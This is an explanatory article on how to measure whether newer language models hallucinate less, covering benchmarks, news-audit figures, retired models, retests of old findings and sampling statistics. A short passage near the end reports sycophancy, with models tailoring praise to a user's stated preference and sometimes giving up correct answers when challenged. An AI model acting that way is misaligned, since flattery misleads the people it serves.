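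Short factual questions show much smaller differences between models once search is on. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 thinking with search. Without search, OpenAI's side-by-side results were 44% for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5 thinking. The gap between the generations is therefore 11 points with search off and about 5 with it on, whereas comparing the old model without search to the new one with it would suggest a gain of 51 points. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so later models with search have hardly any room to improve. The questions and answers are also public, so a search could turn up the answer key.

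### Google's separate tests of memory and search

Google's FACTS suite tests memory and search separately and gives every model the same search engine, Brave. This separates how well a model uses search from the quality of its company's own search tool. The suite also tests answers about images and answers based on a supplied document, and its overall score is the average accuracy across the four parts.

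That average can hide a decline. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8 overall, up from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its score with supplied documents was lower, at 69% compared with 74.2%. Gains in memory and search more than made up for the loss. The overall score also gives no credit for answering "I don't know".

The search questions usually require several steps. One asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a certain status to a drug identified only by its database number. The table gives results for seven of the 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, as percentages of all questions. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions.

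| Model | Memory: right | Memory: abstained | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: abstained | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 74.8 | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 |
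| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 65.0 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |

Upgrading from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus would have helped a customer who uses Claude with search but hurt one who relies on its memory. On the test with search, the net score rose from 57 to 63. On the test without it, Claude 4.5 Opus abstained half as often and gave far more wrong answers, so the net score fell from about −4 to −25.

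Search also narrows the differences between models. Accuracy across the 15 models ranged from 16% to 76% on the memory questions, but only from 60% to 84% on the search questions. GPT-5 mini scored very low on the memory questions but answered more search questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search, because the questions are different. Google deliberately made the search questions hard. It removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and for one group of questions it also removed those that Gemini could answer with search. Before the final filtering, Google tested Gemini models of the time on the largest group of questions both with and without search. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it. This gain is much smaller than the gains on SimpleQA, probably because a model has several chances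 to go wrong on a question that requires several searches.

### NewsGuard's audits of finished products

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of replies that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero.

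Those figures describe two changes that partly offset each other. In its monthly audits, NewsGuard sorts replies into ones that repeat the claim, ones that debunk it and non-responses. If the August figures follow the same scheme, debunks rose from 51% to 65%:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim | False or no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
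| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate" had doubled. But its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), published two weeks earlier, had defined the fail rate as the share of replies that either repeat a false claim or give no response. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among the replies that did answer, the share repeating a false claim rose by a third, from 26% to 35%. For every 100 replies, there were 17 more falsehoods and 14 more debunks, so the 2025 chatbots were better only if the harm of a falsehood is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a debunk.

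The choice of month matters almost as much as the choice of measure. The share of false replies rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as over the whole year to August. The drop from 11 chatbots to ten that month can't explain the jump, because even if the missing chatbot had given no false replies in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. A more likely reason is that NewsGuard tests claims in circulation at the time, and some are harder to recognize as false than others. The June audit, for example, covered the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. If the anniversary had fallen in July, the headline could have been that false replies had barely increased while debunks had risen by almost half.

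The results for individual chatbots rest on very few replies. NewsGuard puts each of ten claims to a chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). In June 2025, the 11 chatbots tested gave 330 replies, or 30 each. *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (Dataconomy, 2025) reported August rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, which would be three and five replies if each chatbot again gave 30. The rates are also probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because some of the prompts are malicious.

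NewsGuard blames the increase on web search, saying that chatbots stopped declining to answer and began repeating unreliable pages. This is plausible, because a chatbot without recent information can only decline or guess when asked about this week's news. But the audit didn't compare the same products with search on and off, and two findings suggest that search isn't the whole explanation. According to Dataconomy, Perplexity went from no false replies in 2024 to 46% in August 2025, and Perplexity was built around web search from the start. In Google's test, models with search still abstained on up to 27% of the questions, so search alone doesn't stop a model from declining.

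Some of the earlier non-responses may have come from company policy rather than a lack of information. In the two weeks before the British election of July 2024, researchers asked three chatbots 100 questions about it. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often refused, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. If a company relaxes such a policy, its chatbot's answer rate will rise even if the model has no more information and is no better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

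Other product audits can show a different trend because they test a different task. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that the BBC and 22 other public media organizations gave chatbots access to their articles and asked about specific stories. About 45% of the replies contained errors, but accuracy was improving. Both trends could be real, since that test measures how well chatbots report news articles, while NewsGuard measures whether they avoid repeating false claims.

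### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same questions every day, because asking each question once can't show whether a chatbot always gets it wrong or only got it wrong that day. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. The charity's fact checkers marked repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

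Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive ones. The most common problems were presenting an old policy or figure as current and giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

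Even modest inconsistency can make a small audit unreliable. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 22 questions correctly on 80% of days, independently of the others. A tester who asks each question once would typically get a score about 9 percentage points above or below 80%. Two such audits would typically differ by about 12 points even if the chatbot had not changed.

A daily record also helps explain why an answer changed. If a chatbot switches back and forth between two answers, the likely causes are chance or varying search results. If it switches once and stays there, a company update or a new web page is more likely. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists consistency over time as one of five things it measures, with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Keeping the questions fixed avoids the main weakness of NewsGuard's series, although some correct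 answers will change as policies change.

Product audits can catch failures that closed-book API tests can't. A model without web search can't choose a bad web page, and a test of facts that never change can't show whether a chatbot will use a benefit rule that has been replaced. Some errors also depend on where people use a chatbot. On social media, for example, people ask chatbots about videos, and Full Fact found that Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

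API tests are better for identifying causes because a tester can fix the model, the instructions and the reasoning effort, run thousands of questions, and turn search on or off. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the ChatGPT of August 2024 again, and even OpenAI couldn't easily restore the web pages ChatGPT would have found then. The most informative test would put the same questions, on the same day, to a model through the API without search, to the same model with search, and to the company's chatbot. The difference between the two API results would show the effect of search, and the difference between the API model with search and the chatbot would show the effect of everything else in the product.

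### Searching for something that does not exist

A question about an invented bookstore tests whether a model without search can detect that it has no information about the store. A model with search also has to interpret the results, which may be empty, show a real store with a similar name, or include a page that describes the invented store as real.

An empty search result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar names people ask about are invented, and that a search never finds anything for those. If the search finds 90% of the real names, a name with no results has a 9% chance of being real. If it finds only 40%, as might happen with small local businesses, the chance is 38%. In either case, a chatbot can accurately say that it found nothing, but it would often be wrong to say that the thing doesn't exist. A good grader would accept the first claim but require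 more evidence for the second.

Models that guess freely from memory may still recognize when information is missing from a text. In 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models about a metric that did not appear in a long document and checked whether they invented evidence for it. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, even though GPT-5.5 had by far the higher AA hallucination rate of the two on AA-Omniscience. It is easier to be sure that information is missing from a document than from the web, though, because a model can read the whole document.

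Search results that nearly match a query are probably harder for a model to handle than empty results. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave enough traces in training data to encourage a guess. A web search can supply similar traces for invented items. For example, a search for a made-up species name that combines two real ones may bring up pages about both species, and a model could blend them into a description of an animal that doesn't exist.

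When a page treats the invention as real, as happened with bixonimania, the model has to judge the source. Good evidence helps greatly with ordinary false claims. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. The best setup's F-score, averaged across the possible verdicts, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. But a fact-check states its verdict, and most invented names have no fact-check.

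To tell whether a chatbot took a false description from a web page or made it up, a tester has to save the pages it found along with its reply. If the pages contain the false description, the chatbot relied on a bad source. If they don't mention the name, the chatbot made the description up or repeated something from its training data, and running the same question with search off can help show which.

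## Old and new models run on the same test

The most direct way to find out whether a newer model hallucinates less than its predecessor is to run both on the same test. The tester gives both models the same questions in the same prompt, matches their reasoning effort and access to search, and has one grader mark all the replies. Any difference in the scores then comes from the models or from chance. If both models are dated snapshots, someone else can repeat the comparison later.

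Results collected at different times often don't come from the same test, even within one paper. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests whether models give up an answer when a supposed expert disagrees. It ranks five models, then reports results for four newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. The newer models were tested on a different date, with fewer questions and a different prompt, so the paper does not rank them against the older ones. A chart that draws one continuous line across two versions of a leaderboard makes the kind of comparison this paper avoids.

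### Settings that are easy to overlook

A prompt can change without the tester noticing. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the date in the system prompt, which holds a model's hidden instructions, by searching for dates that would disrupt six models as much as possible. One such date lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of math word problems by 28 percentage points, and another lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on a test of general knowledge by 19 points. The other four models had no statistically significant losses, and an ordinary date would probably lower scores much less. Still, a tester who runs the old model one year and the new one the next should give both the same date.

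Running order can also matter. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) put six pitches to every model in the same sequence, so differences between replies could have come from the pitch or from a change in the model during the run. Similarly, if a tester finishes the old model before starting the new one, a change in the grader or hosting service in between would affect only one of them. Alternating between the two models avoids this.

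Human graders may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who rate chatbots have raised their standards over time. Its data include 33 dated model snapshots, including a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that people were still rating in June 2024. If a fixed snapshot's ratings fall, the cause must be the raters or the stronger models they compare it with. Having people grade old and new replies together in mixed order removes this problem.

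The same prompt may suit one model better than another. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared earlier and later versions of ChatGPT, and some headlines asked whether it was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that this was probably an oversimplification. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had lost any ability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and it needed slightly different ones to demonstrate the same abilities. A tester can guard against this by choosing several wordings in advance and giving all of them to both models.

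### Retired models and outdated questions

Companies can withdraw an old model within weeks of a test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tracked 15 models after its measurements ended on June 11, 2026. The service its researchers had used stopped offering the first model on June 16, and by August 17 it had stopped offering ten. Nobody could have checked half of the paper if the researchers had not saved the raw outputs.

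One of the missing models was Google's Gemma 3 12B. Unlike a closed model, anyone can download it, so a tester could still run it on other hardware, though perhaps not with the same settings. For a similar reason, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), which compares the publication dates of 5,242 papers with the retirement dates of the models they mention, treats downloadable models as never retiring.

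A model that is still available may have changed since its release. *Auditing a Moving Target* proposes that an outside auditor can't tell when this happens, because the company controls both the model and the information about it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which gave fixed prompts to 44 models, cautions that it tested the older ones as companies served them at the time of testing. Rerunning an old model therefore gives better evidence of how it compares with the new one today than of how it behaved at launch.

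The age of the questions can also skew the comparison. A newer model may have seen a public question in training, so *Low-Cost Assays* recommends adding fresh material alongside the fixed set. Questions about recent events also favor the newer model, because the older one had no chance to learn the answers. An outdated answer key favors the older model. A key that still gives China as the most populous country, for example, penalizes a model for answering India. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in five popular tests of factual knowledge.

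To compare what two models know, a tester can use only facts settled before the older model's training ended. Later events are useful in a separate test of abstention, where the older model's best reply is that it doesn't know.

Even a careful rerun can't show why the newer model did better. Size and training methods change along with release dates, as *Low-Cost Assays* acknowledges, so the improvement may have little to do with efforts to reduce hallucination.

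### Fifty findings retested at Stanford

People often repeat old results as if they described current models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, gives the example "Large language models achieve 68%", which presents one measurement as if it applied to whatever models exist when someone reads it.

In November 2026, Zou followed up with a much larger retest. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, using the same setup for each finding on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to how each effect changed with release date, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 30, 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three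 had grown stronger.

The high rate of invented references is among the expired findings. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up citations, though some models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the newest leading models as at or approaching zero.

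However, "expired" is a looser standard than "almost vanished". A fifth of 55% is 11%, so if the effect is the share of fake citations, the finding would expire even if one citation in nine were still fake. The verdict also depends on the trend line, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. GPT-3.5 is too old to be one of the 20 models, so the comparison with 55% also depends on whether the two teams judged citations the same way.

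In their summary of the citation result, Queen and Zou don't state whether search was off or how they counted refusals to give references. The drop could therefore reflect better recall, more caution, search, or a mix of these.

Results on a harder task are much less encouraging. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, meaning that those responses named no indexed paper, and only 31.8% of responses were correct in every detail checked. One likely reason for the difference is that a model writing a literature review can choose well-known works, while a biomedical passage may need a particular paper. Most of the fabrications were new, since the models rarely repeated fake references already circulating in the literature.

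Two other findings in the Stanford study relate more closely to fabrication in general. Models still invent software package names and hallucinate about niche subjects, but less than in the original studies, and Queen and Zou class both effects as weakened.

The results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are also mixed. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more") presents it as a growing weakness. This is true of one form, in which a model adjusts its praise to match the user's stated preference. The finding that models abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it has expired. In total, six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception have expired.

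The choice of findings probably exaggerates the overall improvement, because researchers tend to publish, and others to cite, weaknesses that are severe in the models of the day. This puts the older models at a disadvantage, as does SimpleQA's selection of questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Developers can also train models to avoid a famous failure, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", without fixing less famous ones.

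### One researcher's life as a test

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a much smaller test that uses one fixed prompt. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, asked models through their APIs for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself. An obscure living person makes a good subject because models know a little about him and he can check every claim. The paper's text refers to 29 models, but its full table lists 33, of which 13 made no errors.

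The counts do not fall steadily from one generation to the next:

| Older model | Errors | Newer model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | GPT-5.1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | o4-mini | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 4 | Grok 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |

Each count covers one biography, so a difference of two errors could easily be due to chance. Monperrus also ran the queries on different dates between April 2025 and February 2026. Some queries used model names ending in "latest", which a company can later point to a different version.

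A bigger weakness is that the benchmark counts errors but not the total number of claims in each reply. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one eight times as long and made at least ten. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized figure named Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts this as correct, since he isn't a public figure, but considers the missing biography a different kind of failure. The results table omits Qwen3-235B, but under the benchmark's rule it would have had no errors, the same as a model that wrote an accurate biography. Counting true statements as well would distinguish these two cases.

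The test will also be hard to reuse. The paper gives the correct version of many details that models got wrong, including his birth year and doctoral supervisor, so later models may learn them from it.

### Linking scores across a version break

When a leaderboard changes its questions, its makers can sometimes connect the old scores to the new ones by running a few models on both versions. In this invented example, models A, B and C run on both versions. Another model was retired before version 2, and a new one runs only on version 2. The last two columns show two ways the change could affect accuracy.

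| Model | Version 1 | Version 2, equal effect | Version 2, unequal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Retired model | 58% | – | – |
| New model | – | 55% | 55% |

If the effect is equal, all three shared models lose 10 percentage points. The new model's 55% then equals about 65% on version 1, which is 7 points better than the retired model.

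If the effect is unequal, the average loss is still 10 points, so the same calculation gives the same answer. But B lost 2 points and C lost 18. The new model's score could be equivalent to anything from 57% to 73% on version 1, depending on which of them it resembles. That would put it anywhere from one point below the retired model to 15 points above it.

A new version of a test can change models' scores by very different amounts. When AA-Omniscience moved to version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon's AA hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51% to 50%. Suppose a new model has a rate of 20% on version 1.1. Its estimated rate on the old version is 21% if we add back Astra's 1-point drop, and 31% if we add back Argon's 11-point drop. If we instead assume that rates change in proportion, Argon's figures give an estimate of 75%.

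A link is more reliable with many shared models, especially if they abstain about as often as the new model. If the change shifted their scores by very different amounts, starting a new trend line is safer.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even on an unchanged test, a score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error from that choice is:

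**Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

The standard error is largest when p is 50%, at about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions, as in SimpleQA Verified, and 0.9 points with 3,000, as in AA-Omniscience v1.1. A model's score on an unlimited supply of similar questions would usually be within two standard errors of its measured score, or about 3 points on the first test and 2 points on the second. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

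If two models answer different sets of questions, the difference between their scores carries the uncertainty of both. With 1,000 questions each and scores near 50%, that difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

If both models answer the same questions, the comparison is usually more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The difference between the scores then depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the old model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 530. On 65 questions only the new model is right, and on 35 only the old one is. The new model leads by 3 points, and using the same questions reduces the standard error of that lead to about 1 point.

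If the models were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would happen only about four times in 1,000. McNemar's test is based on this reasoning. *The Date You Didn't Set* uses the test to compare a model's answers under different dates. It also reports that overall accuracy can hide many changes. For the four models without significant losses, choosing a separate date for each prompt changed up to 28% of the results from right to wrong or the reverse, but moved accuracy by at most 6.2 points.

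Pairing helps less when two models tend to fail on different questions. If their answers in the example were unrelated, they would disagree on about 500 questions, and the standard error would return to 2.2 points. Successive models from one company probably fail on many of the same questions, so pairing should work well for them.

Anyone who compares many models will also find some differences that look significant by chance. A leaderboard with 40 models has 780 possible pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about 39 pairs would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Adding more questions to the test won't fix this, nor will it correct a biased grader or a leaked answer key.

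Comparing the two models' replies to each question can also help separate knowledge from caution. A tester who saves every reply can count how often the new model corrects the old model's wrong answers, how often it abstains instead, and how often it answers wrongly where the old model abstained.
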